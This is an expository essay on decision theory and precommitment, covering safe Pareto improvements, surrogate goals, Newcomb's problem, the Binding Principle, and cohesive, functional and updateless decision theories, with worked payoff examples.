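The scheme depends on the agents' pay. If the sisters played for themselves and a clash gave each of them 1 instead of 0, they would have more reason to press. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each would press two thirds of the time instead of half. They would clash in 44% of disputes and average 2.67 each, so they would be worse off even though each clash did less harm.

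Such a scheme therefore depends on an assumption about how people play. According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), if two games have the same structure and neither contains a strictly dominated move, the players will reach corresponding outcomes in both. Without an assumption of this kind, it can be hard to say which of two games is better for the players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. The better choice depends on which equilibrium they would reach in Chicken.

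### When an improvement exists

A less harmful form of conflict is not always available. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who choose moves on paper and bind themselves to act according to what they have written. The players' incentives stay the same only if each player's new payoffs equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

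Chicken with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0 has no safe Pareto improvement of this kind, even if the players can pay each other. Every outcome except the crash gives them the maximum total of 8, so neither player's payoff in those outcomes can rise without reducing the other's. If the payoffs of 6, 4 and 2 have to stay the same, the crash payoff of 0 does too. Payments can help when the game is less symmetrical. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, Row gains more from winning than Column does, and an agreement raises Row's crash payoff from −9 to −6 without changing Column's payoffs.

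An outsider can help even in the symmetrical game. The players sell a security beforehand, and if both write "dare", they swerve instead and pay its holder a total of 8. Each still ends up with 0, so they have the same reason as before to avoid both writing "dare". A buyer who expects this to happen one time in four would pay up to 2 for the security. If the players receive 2 and share it equally, each averages 4 instead of 3.

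The buyer must not be able to influence how the players play the game, and the players must not make other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, the players could raise the price by making the bad outcome more likely. The price must also not change the players' beliefs about each other, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the proceeds in escrow and the price secret until the game is over. Unlike the players, the buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

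Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for improvements in randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting players combine written choices with payments produced larger and much more frequent improvements than earlier methods. But many games have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they let one player gain at the other's expense. The method can thus leave the players with a smaller bargaining problem of the same kind.

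### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing and a rule for renegotiating. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome and both programs have suitable rules, they switch to an outcome better for both. In Chicken, for example, two programs that would both dare by default could both swerve instead.

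This construction allows the players to have definite and conflicting beliefs about how the game will go, as when each is confident that the other will swerve. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about these beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate. One of these assumptions is that she believes other programs will not treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. Each player is then also willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee both of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 2 in Chicken with the payoffs above.

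Renegotiation is a safe improvement only compared with what the same default programs would have done without it. A player who expects to renegotiate may write a more aggressive default. Suppose renegotiation raises each player's payoff from a clash from 0 to 2. Daring then gives a player 6 if the other swerves and 2 if the other dares, while swerving gives 4 and 2, so daring is never worse. If both always dare and then renegotiate to 2 each, they do worse than the average of 3 they could have had in the original game. Players therefore need some assurance that the prospect of renegotiation has not increased the other side's demands.

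### Redirecting a threat

An older version of the idea deals directly with extortion. The possible victim adopts an additional goal, so that an extortionist can threaten the new goal instead of something she originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the following year.

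The shopkeeper, for instance, might make herself as unwilling to see a worthless vase broken as to see her window broken. The extortionist can then threaten the vase and expect her to pay just as often. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses only the vase. This works only if he believes that she has changed and she is equally willing to pay in both cases. If she would pay less readily to save the vase, he would go back to threatening the window. The method reduces the damage when he carries out a threat, but it does not stop him from making threats or collecting money.

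These schemes all rely on binding agreements or changes of goal, so people have to arrange them before other commitments rule them out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may lock in commitments incompatible with such improvements or weaken other parties' incentives to agree to them. For example, a developer might forbid a system ever to change its goals, as a sensible precaution against misbehaviour. If the system later faced an extortionist, it could not adopt a surrogate goal.

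## When there is no chance to commit in advance

A commitment device helps only someone who can set it up in time. Parfit's traveller could have left the reward with a friend in town, to be handed to whoever drove him home, but he didn't know that his car would break down. Philosophers have mostly used Newcomb's problem to study what a person should do without such an opportunity. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

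### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both. The predictor has played a thousand times before and has always been right. It has already left, so the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

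| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about this choice. Under both, an agent picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if she performs the act. An evidential agent uses the probability she would assign to the outcome if she learned that she had performed the act, so she picks the act that would be the best news. A causal agent uses the probability that the act would lead to the outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect.

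The Arbital article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference between evidential and causal agents with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is almost certainly true, because somebody shot him, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is much more doubtful. An evidential agent thinks about her own acts using conditionals like the first, while a causal agent uses conditionals like the second.

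Suppose both agents consider the predictor 99% reliable. The evidential agent expects $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, because there is then only a 1% chance that the opaque box contains the million. So she takes one box. The causal agent starts from some probability *p* that the opaque box is full, which his choice cannot change. He expects *p* times $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 more from both, so he takes both whatever *p* is.

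David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar players is a Newcomb problem. Let *s* be the chance that Column makes the same choice as Row. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, a Row who follows evidential decision theory expects 4*s* from cooperating and 6 − 4*s* from defecting, so he cooperates if *s* is above 75%. A Row who follows causal decision theory defects however similar they are, because his choice has no effect on hers.

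### A warning before the prediction

Suppose the causal agent learns about the game a day before the predictor examines him. He can sign a contract under which he forfeits $5,000 if he takes the transparent box. The predictor will see that he will take only the opaque box and will put $1,000,000 in it. Signing therefore causes him to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so he should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for the contract. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, supports taking both boxes in the ordinary game but considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit at this stage should.

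A causal agent who commits to taking one box still wants both, so his commitment has to withstand his own later efforts to escape it. Arbital describes such an agent paying $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot him unless he leaves the $1,000 behind. If he unexpectedly got the chance later, he would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. If the predictor foresaw this too, the opaque box would be empty and he would go home with $800.

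Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without making a decision. On this view, the success of people who bind themselves does not show that taking one box is right for someone who still has a choice.

### After the prediction

Suppose the causal agent hears about the game a minute after the predictor has left, and someone offers him the same contract for free. He refuses, because signing cannot change what is in the opaque box and would cost him the $1,000 he can see. He takes both boxes and gets $1,000, since the predictor expected him to and left the opaque box empty.

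A more cautious agent might bind himself in childhood, in case he ever meets a predictor. Meacham rules this out by supposing that the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, so binding himself at any age could not affect what is in the box. A causal agent then takes both boxes even if he has been able to bind himself since birth, while an evidential agent takes one box and gets the million.

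The evidential agent does worse in a different version, proposed by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has again filled the second box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. If she sees the million, leaving the $1,000 gives her no further evidence that the million is there, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty. She would do better to bind herself, before she looks, to taking only the second box.

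When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of those who favoured taking one box were evidential reasoners. Many reasoned that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there, and agreed after some discussion that this argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. The argument is better for someone who hears about the game in advance than for someone who had no chance to commit.

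Parfit's traveller is in much the same position as someone looking at two transparent boxes. In Arbital's version, the driver wants $1,000 and the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. Once in town, a causal traveller keeps his money, as Parfit's would have, and so does an evidential traveller. She already knows she is safe, so if she refuses to pay, she concludes that the driver misread her face. The driver can foresee both refusals and leaves both travellers in the desert.

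Unlike the player in Newcomb's problem, the traveller learns about his situation before the driver decides. He would gladly bind himself on the spot and lacks only a device for doing so. He could have arranged one before he set out if he had thought of it.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A program that can change its own code can commit itself at any time, but it can't change a prediction that has already been made. Suppose a causal program can replace itself at seven o'clock with any program it likes. If a predictor will read the new code, installing a program that takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in that box. But if the predictor read the old code yesterday, its prediction is already fixed, and a program that takes both boxes will collect $1,000 more than a program that takes one.

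The causal program therefore writes a successor, described in Arbital's *Son of CDT*, that takes one box if the predictor examined it after it was written. The successor takes both boxes if the predictor examined only the original program and inferred what the successor would be like. That predictor can foresee this, so the successor gets only $1,000. Any programs the successor writes will keep the same cut-off date.

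When a program is copied also affects whether it cooperates with its copy. Suppose a program rewrites its own code at seven. It also sends a copy of itself to a distant computer, and the two later play a prisoner's dilemma without being able to observe each other. If the copy left after seven, both run the code that the original wrote at seven, so each treats the other's choice as depending on that code. They cooperate and get 4 each. If the copy left at six and both programs rewrote themselves at seven, each treats the other's choice as beyond its influence. They defect and get 2 each, although they are just as similar as in the first case.

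Critics find this dependence on timing arbitrary. Arbital mockingly calls the time of the rewrite "a special moment of magical significance" to the new program. A predictor that examined the program at 6:59 may be just as accurate as one that examines it at 7:01, and the payoffs are the same.

A causal theorist can reply that the date matters because rewriting the code can affect only what happens afterwards, just as a new lock gives no protection against yesterday's burglar. The comparison is imperfect because the burglar did not choose the house by predicting today's lock, whereas the early predictor did base its decision on what the program would become. It would have left the million for a program that was going to take one box.

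### Whether paying to decide early is inconsistent

Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent who pays to decide early is inconsistent over time. He compares this with the Allais paradox, in which people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that there is only a 34% chance of getting to make it.

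Somebody could make money from a person with these preferences by offering her a game. At noon he will roll a hundred-sided die, and the game will continue only if it shows 34 or less. A switch, initially set to the certain prize, determines whether she then gets that prize or the gamble. Before the roll, she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, she pays another penny to move it back, so she has spent two cents and the switch is where it started. The agent who pays $100 for an armed assistant and another $100 to get rid of him seems to be making the same mistake.

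Causal theorists can answer that he is not. The woman with the switch changes her mind about which prize she prefers, but the causal agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every point. He binds himself for the same reason Column does in McClennen's game, to influence what someone else does, and he can do that only by deciding early.

Yudkowsky responds with a test based only on outcomes. He calls a problem time-invariant if everyone who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome, no matter when they decided to perform it. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because the predictor recognises people who will decide at the last second to take one box as reliably as people who signed a contract to do so the week before. Both groups get the million, but those who signed have also paid for the contract. Yudkowsky thinks that needing to pay to decide early in such a problem is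 a sign of inconsistency.

A causal theorist will say that the two groups get the same money, but only those who signed early did anything to obtain it, because signing caused the predictor to fill the box. Those who decided late gave up $1,000 for nothing, since their box was already full. Yudkowsky considers this distinction just the quirk that makes the causal agent inconsistent, but he concedes that he has not yet shown that outcomes alone should settle the matter. His test compares people who decide at different times, whereas a causal agent wants to know what he would get from each act now open to him.

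The argument also applies only if the other party can predict late deciders as well as early ones. Yudkowsky notes that this may not be true in McClennen's game, where Column may have to commit herself in a way that Row can check. Most dealings between strangers are probably more like that game than like Newcomb's problem.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also appeal to consistency over time, but they focus on the person's state of mind. They argue that a rational person's mental states fit together from one moment to the next, and that she should decide against that background. They compare this to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. On their view, this supports taking one box.

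### Newcomb's Soda

Evidential agents also sometimes want to bind themselves. Yudkowsky shows this with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Participants in a trial drink one of two sodas, with an even chance of each, without knowing which. One soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other causes an unconscious desire for vanilla. They then choose an ice cream. Everyone who drank the soda that causes a desire for chocolate receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the soda that causes a desire for it.

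| | Drank the chocolate soda | Drank the vanilla soda |
|---|---|---|
| **Eats chocolate ice cream** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Eats vanilla ice cream** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but there is no predictor. When an evidential agent chooses a flavour after drinking the soda, she expects $900,000 on average from eating chocolate and $101,000 from eating vanilla, so she eats chocolate. Before she drinks the soda, however, deciding on a flavour gives her no evidence about which soda she will get, so committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 on average and committing to chocolate $500,000. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. A causal agent eats vanilla without having to bind herself.

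The evidential agent could defend herself by saying that her choice is evidence about the soda only after she has drunk it. Yudkowsky replies that the soda and the ice cream determine what she gets, no matter when she made up her mind. He argues that if this excuse fails, the causal agent's should too.

He put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three chose one box and vanilla ice cream, though one of them first said chocolate. The fourth chose both boxes and vanilla. Four friends are not a representative sample, but the majority's answers are interesting because neither theory yields that combination at the time of choice. Yet agents of both kinds would bind themselves to it if they could do so early enough.

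In another case, which Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, an evidential agent does worse than a causal one. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A winning bet on the Yankees earns $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox earns $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win or lose it. The evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whichever she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. The evidential agent would do just as well if she bound herself to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictions.

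### The Binding Principle

One response is that such losses do not count against a theory if its followers could have avoided them by binding themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne proposed this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004), the source of the story about Eve and the infinitely divided apple. They are causal theorists, and they accept that if Eve cannot bind herself or influence her later choices, she must rationally take every piece and lose Eden.

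To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers who all want what is best for her. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece. The adviser for piece 37 knows that she cannot influence the others and that Eve is better off with the piece whatever they decide, so she takes it. The other advisers take their pieces for the same reason. No adviser has made a mistake, but they had no way to coordinate.

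Arntzenius and colleagues think that Eve is in the same position when she decides about one piece at a time. They also reject the idea that each of her choices is rational but the whole series is not, on the grounds that people only face particular decisions at particular times. They conclude that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

Even a very reliable binding device might not save Eve. Suppose she binds herself to refuse all further pieces, but each piece still carries an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she will take it anyway. Since infinitely many pieces are left, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

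Meacham generalizes the position of Arntzenius and colleagues into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this is what they meant.

The principle helps evidential theory more than causal theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a common argument against causal theory, that its followers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money. Causal theorists can answer that evidential agents also do badly, with the transparent boxes and the baseball bets. But evidential agents could avoid those losses by binding themselves, so under the principle the losses don't count against evidential theory. Causal theory still has to answer for the agent whose choice someone predicted before he was born, because he loses the million even if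 he can bind himself.

One might try to show that evidential agents face a similar problem by imagining one who is born already knowing what is in both boxes. She would take both, and binding would not help her either. Meacham answers that the argument from wealth applies to people who expect one choice to make them richer and then make the other. This agent never expects to get richer by taking one box, since she has always known what both contain.

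### Meacham's objection

Meacham himself rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it with a defence of causal theory in another puzzle from Gibbard and Harper. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago from a reliable prediction, names the city where he will look for a certain man tomorrow. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if Death is in the city he chooses. If the man follows causal theory, leaning towards either city gives him evidence that Death will be there, so the other city looks better.

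Some defenders suggest that the man toss a coin to decide. If Death cannot predict the toss, the man has an even chance of surviving, and his decision is no longer unstable. Meacham objects that this changes the problem. The man in the story had two options and almost no hope, and the coin gives him more options and a method that Death cannot foresee. If a theory gives him bad advice when he has no coin, it is irrelevant that it would give him good advice if he had one.

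He thinks the same is true of binding. An Eve who can bind herself has options that the Eve in the story lacks, so her success doesn't justify advice that ruins the Eve who can't. Being able to bind herself would help the Eve in the story, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks a theory may ignore everyone who isn't omniscient.

Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result does not count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This does not help causal theory, because some rules, including one of Meacham's own, keep Eve in Eden without binding.

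His objection is a convincing reply to the Binding Principle, but it does not show that taking both boxes is a mistake. Schwarz and other causal theorists who think that choice is correct need to explain why getting only $1,000 is no sign of bad reasoning, but they do not need to excuse the choice.

### The cost of devices and the cases nobody foresees

There are also practical objections to relying on precommitment devices. Suppose a causal agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that he will ever meet Newcomb's predictor. Binding himself in advance to take one box is then worth about $1 to him on average, so by his own standards it is sensible not to pay $100 for it. But if the predictor does appear, someone who would have taken one box without a device gets the million without having paid for one.

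Someone who relies on precommitment would need a commitment device for stranded cars, harvests and every other situation in which another person might want to know what he will do later. Even if each device were easy to set up, he could not write a contract for a situation that has never occurred to him. Parfit's traveller could easily have imagined a breakdown, but he had no particular reason to think about how he would pay a stranger who could read his face.

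He could try to cover every case at once by binding himself to do whatever he would have bound himself to do if he had foreseen it. A court would struggle to enforce this, because it would have to work out what he would have wanted in a situation he never considered. A program that can rewrite itself might install such a rule directly. But it would then make its later decisions by that rule, and would have used causal theory only to choose it.

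### The best case for causal theory with precommitment

The strongest defence relies on the distinction that Kavka, Parfit and Lewis drew against Gauthier, between a disposition worth having and a rational act. Arbital quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the psychologist who made the prediction knew what type of person she was, so the million was never there for her and $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but she envies Irene's options without approving of her choice, because Irene settled for $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000.

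Schwarz discusses a related argument about a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes, and a person who knows this hardly needs to hear the advice.

Causal theorists often add that the predictor rewards irrationality. Arbital objects that it pays everyone who takes one box, whatever their reasons, even someone who always picks the first option in alphabetical order. It would be different if the predictor hit causal theorists on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they chose. The objection is fair, but Joyce's argument survives it. Even if the predictor cares only about what people do, it has already decided whether to pay Rachel, and nothing she does now can change that.

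The theory can still recommend precommitment, because binding oneself is an act with its own effects. Economists use the same reasoning about central banks. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government may want the public to expect low inflation but have reason to allow higher inflation once people have acted on that expectation. Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter pointed out in 1982 that this resembles Newcomb's problem. Economists who accept Kydland and Prescott's conclusion usually recommend rules or institutions that limit what the government can do later, rather than a new theory of rational choice.

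On this defence, causal theory with precommitment produces cooperation wherever a suitable device is available and its burdens are acceptable. It fails where someone judges a person before he can bind himself, or by something that no device can change. If most partners can check a contract more easily than they can read a mind, such failures should be uncommon.

The defence is hardest to maintain in the desert case. The driver refuses to help because she wants to be paid and correctly expects that she won't be, not because she rewards odd behaviour. A defender has to hold that a traveller with no way to commit in advance reasons correctly and is merely unlucky, even though he dies and the driver misses out on $1,000.

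## Decision theories that choose as if already committed

If Parfit's traveller could have bound himself in the desert to pay, he would have done so and lived. Several decision theories generalize this into the rule that an agent should do what he would have wanted to bind himself to do, even if he never had the chance. A traveller who follows this rule will pay once he is in town, and the driver can foresee this, so she takes him there. He needs no contract or deposit, and he doesn't have to anticipate the breakdown.

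These theories mostly compare policies instead of single acts. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation she might face. The theories disagree about which probabilities she should use to compare policies, and about what else would be different if she followed a different policy.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham offers cohesive decision theory as proof that a rule can let Eve stay in Eden without giving her a binding device. The agent compares policies by her initial credences, meaning the probabilities she assigned before she learned anything. The cohesive expected utility of a policy *S* is

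CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

where the sum covers every way *w* that the world might turn out. The term *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the initial probability of *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *iu*(*w*) is the value she initially places on *w*. She finds the policy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for her present situation.

Suppose the traveller initially thought he had a one in a thousand chance of ever being stranded, and that drivers judge promises correctly 99% of the time. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, and the driver wants $1,000. A policy of paying loses him $10,990 on average when stranded, or about $11 overall, while a policy of refusing loses him $990,000 on average when stranded, or $990 overall. So he pays, even though he now knows he is safe in town, because the calculation does not use that knowledge.

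The agent still uses what she learns, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. Her evidence determines which part of the policy applies, but not how she ranks policies. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she does not need an earlier plan. Meacham stresses that following the theory takes no more willpower or foresight than following standard decision theory.

One can read the supposition in the formula causally or evidentially. On the evidential reading, the agent takes only one of Newcomb's boxes, even if both are transparent. On the causal reading, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start of her life, and a commitment made then can influence only later predictions. So she pays the driver, but takes both boxes if the predictor examined her situation before she was born.

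A harder question is which credences count as initial. Meacham prefers the credences a person ought to have if she had no evidence, because he finds it arbitrary to use the first ones she happened to have. Some philosophers think these credences are the same for everyone, while others think they can differ. If they can differ, two people with the same evidence and desires might have to act differently.

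People have also asked Meacham why anyone should act on credences she no longer holds. He replies that those who ask this are assuming that the reasonable act is the one standard theory recommends, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't help an agent find the right initial credences.

The theory also assumes that an agent will follow the policy it selects. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. She would be better off with an ordinary precommitment device, such as a friend who promises to keep her at home.

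### Treating a choice as the output of a procedure

In his timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky treats a choice as the output of a computation that other people may also run or predict. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if two agents use the same decision procedure and have the same information, neither can suppose that the procedure will give them different answers.

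Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops this into a more general theory, in which two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. An agent who follows the theory asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. The table compares her with causal and evidential agents.

| Agent | What she supposes | What she lets change as a result |
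|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | She learns that she has done *a* | Everything that *a* is evidence about |
| **Causal** | Her act is *a* | Only what the act causes |
| **Functional** | Her procedure's output is *a* | Everything that depends on that output, including copies and predictions |

Formally, the functional agent picks the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)). *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what she has observed, and *F*(*x*) is the output of her decision procedure when it receives *x*. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable in her model of the world and recalculates whatever depends on it. A causal agent applies the operator to her physical act instead.

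Suppose two copies of a functional agent play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0. If their procedure outputs "cooperate", each gets 4, and if it outputs "defect", each gets 2. The payoffs of 6 and 0 would require one procedure to give two outputs from the same input, so neither agent considers them, and both cooperate. It doesn't matter when somebody made the copy, though it did matter for the causal program that rewrote itself at seven o'clock. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what the writer Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality.

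Evidential agents also cooperate with their copies, but they respond even to correlations that nobody's reasoning produced. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, in an imaginary world where smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on the output of her decision procedure. For the same reason, she eats vanilla ice cream in Newcomb's Soda but takes only one box in Newcomb's problem.

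In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) apply the theory to the man who has an appointment with Death. If he supposes that his procedure outputs "Aleppo", he expects Death in Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus. His prospects are equally poor in both cities, so leaning towards one does not make the other look better, and his decision is stable.

### Choosing a policy before looking at the evidence

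In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him on tails. He explains this to her after the coin has landed tails.

Paying now brings her nothing. But judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she had heard about the game in time, she would gladly have committed to paying. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, she should hand over the $100.

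An updateless agent uses her initial probabilities to compare policies, as Meacham's agent does, and treats her policy as a procedure that others may run or predict, as Yudkowsky's agent does. Levinstein and Soares describe functional decision theory as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. In functional decision theory's formula, the observation *x* is an input to the procedure rather than evidence that rules out worlds where the coin landed heads, so a functional agent also pays.

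Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy rather than one output at a time. This matters if, for example, one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win a prize only by going to different rooms. Both can follow the policy "left if I see 1, right if I see 2". If each considers only what to do with her own number, she first has to guess what their shared decision procedure does with the other number.

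Such an agent also never has a reason to avoid information. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes. A functional agent follows the same policy with or without the blindfold.

Paying is harder to accept in counterfactual mugging than in the traveller's case, because the traveller has received something for his $1,000, while the person who pays the mugger has received nothing and never will. Gauthier's revised test distinguishes the cases by whether someone ends up better off than if she had made no commitment. The traveller does, but the person who pays the mugger ends up $100 worse off.

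The advice also depends on the agent's initial credences. Paying is a worthwhile policy only if the initial probability of heads is above about 1%, as it is with an ordinary coin. But suppose the mugger uses a mathematical fact instead, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. If the agent's initial credences already include all of arithmetic, she gives no weight to a world where the digit is different, so she refuses. She pays only if she judges policies as though she did not yet know the digit.

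It is unclear how much else she should disregard. If she disregarded everything she had learned, she would not even know what kind of universe she was in or whether it contained predictors.

### What the other party has to be like

None of these theories recommends cooperating with everyone. Suppose Row follows functional decision theory, and *d* is the chance that Column runs the same procedure with the same information. If she does, cooperating brings him 4 instead of 2. If she doesn't, her choice is independent of his, and cooperating brings him 2 less than defecting whatever she chooses. He therefore cooperates only if *d* is above one half. He defects against someone who cooperates nine times in ten for reasons of her own, because defecting brings him 5.6 on average and cooperating brings him 3.6.

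Suppose Column makes the same choice as Row 80% of the time because they grew up in the same town. If Row follows evidential decision theory, he cooperates. If he follows functional decision theory, he has to decide whether they learned the same way of reasoning there, so that their choices depend on a shared procedure, or merely picked up similar habits. Few strangers know enough about each other to tell which.

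Prediction can replace similarity when one player moves first. Suppose the second player is a functional agent, and the first player correctly predicts her choice with probability *a*. He cooperates if he expects her to cooperate and defects otherwise. Her average payoff is 2 + 2*a* if her policy is to cooperate and 6 − 4*a* if it is to defect, so she cooperates only if *a* is above two thirds. The driver can be much less accurate. If the traveller has $1,000,000 at stake and the price is $1,000, an accuracy of 50.03% is enough.

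Even in ordinary cases, real observers may not judge a functional agent accurately enough for her to do better by cooperating. If a first player judged her only as accurately as the students in the 1993 experiment judged each other, she would average about 3.8 by cooperating and 4.4 by defecting, so under her own theory she should defect. She should also imitate a cooperator's manner if that worked and took little effort.

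An agent that follows functional decision theory thus doesn't need a commitment device, but others still need to believe that it follows the theory. Someone who only claims to follow it gains as much from being trusted as any other cheat. Since each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, agents that do follow the theory can still end up in a commitment race.

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

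The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tried to make cooperation in the one-shot dilemma rational by changing the definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's choice as given. Spohn's dependency equilibrium, proposed in 2007, allows the players' choices to be correlated. Each player's move must have the highest expected payoff for her, calculated from the probabilities of the other's moves conditional on her own.

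Suppose both players cooperate with probability 98.98%, both defect with probability 1%, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.01%. If Row cooperates, Column almost certainly does too, so he expects a payoff of just under 4. If he defects, she cooperates only about one time in a hundred, so he expects about 2.04. Cooperating is therefore better for Row, and likewise for Column. Spohn's definition lets the small probabilities shrink towards zero while these comparisons still hold, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

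Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium, so the definition permits cooperation without requiring it. It also doesn't explain why the choices of two people in separate cells should be correlated at all. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Spohn argued that a causal theorist can include her own state of mind in her model of the situation, as a cause of her act. If that state also causes the prediction, he thinks, she should take one box in Newcomb's problem and drink Kavka's toxin. The argument extends to the prisoner's dilemma only if the players' deliberations have a common cause, which is close to what a Row who follows functional decision theory needs to know about Column.

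### Whether predictors reward irrationality

Gibbard and Harper charged that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrationality. Meacham thinks this charge shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. An evidential theorist can answer that an act that predictably brings a million dollars is not irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the charge is persuasive only against a theory that people already have reason to reject. For example, a rule that tells people to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet might succeed once because a predictor favours alphabetical choosers. Its failures elsewhere would show that the success was a fluke. But whether it is rational to take one box is the question in dispute. Like Arbital, they consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to what people will do, not to how they decide.

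In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) doubts that this is a neutral test of fairness. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on the contents of a box, which the player cannot control. Schwarz accepts that among purely selfish agents, functional ones often do better on average than causal ones, partly because they get into better situations. But he thinks it is more relevant to compare what the two get from the same situation. If both see $1 million in a transparent box, the causal agent leaves with $1,000 more.

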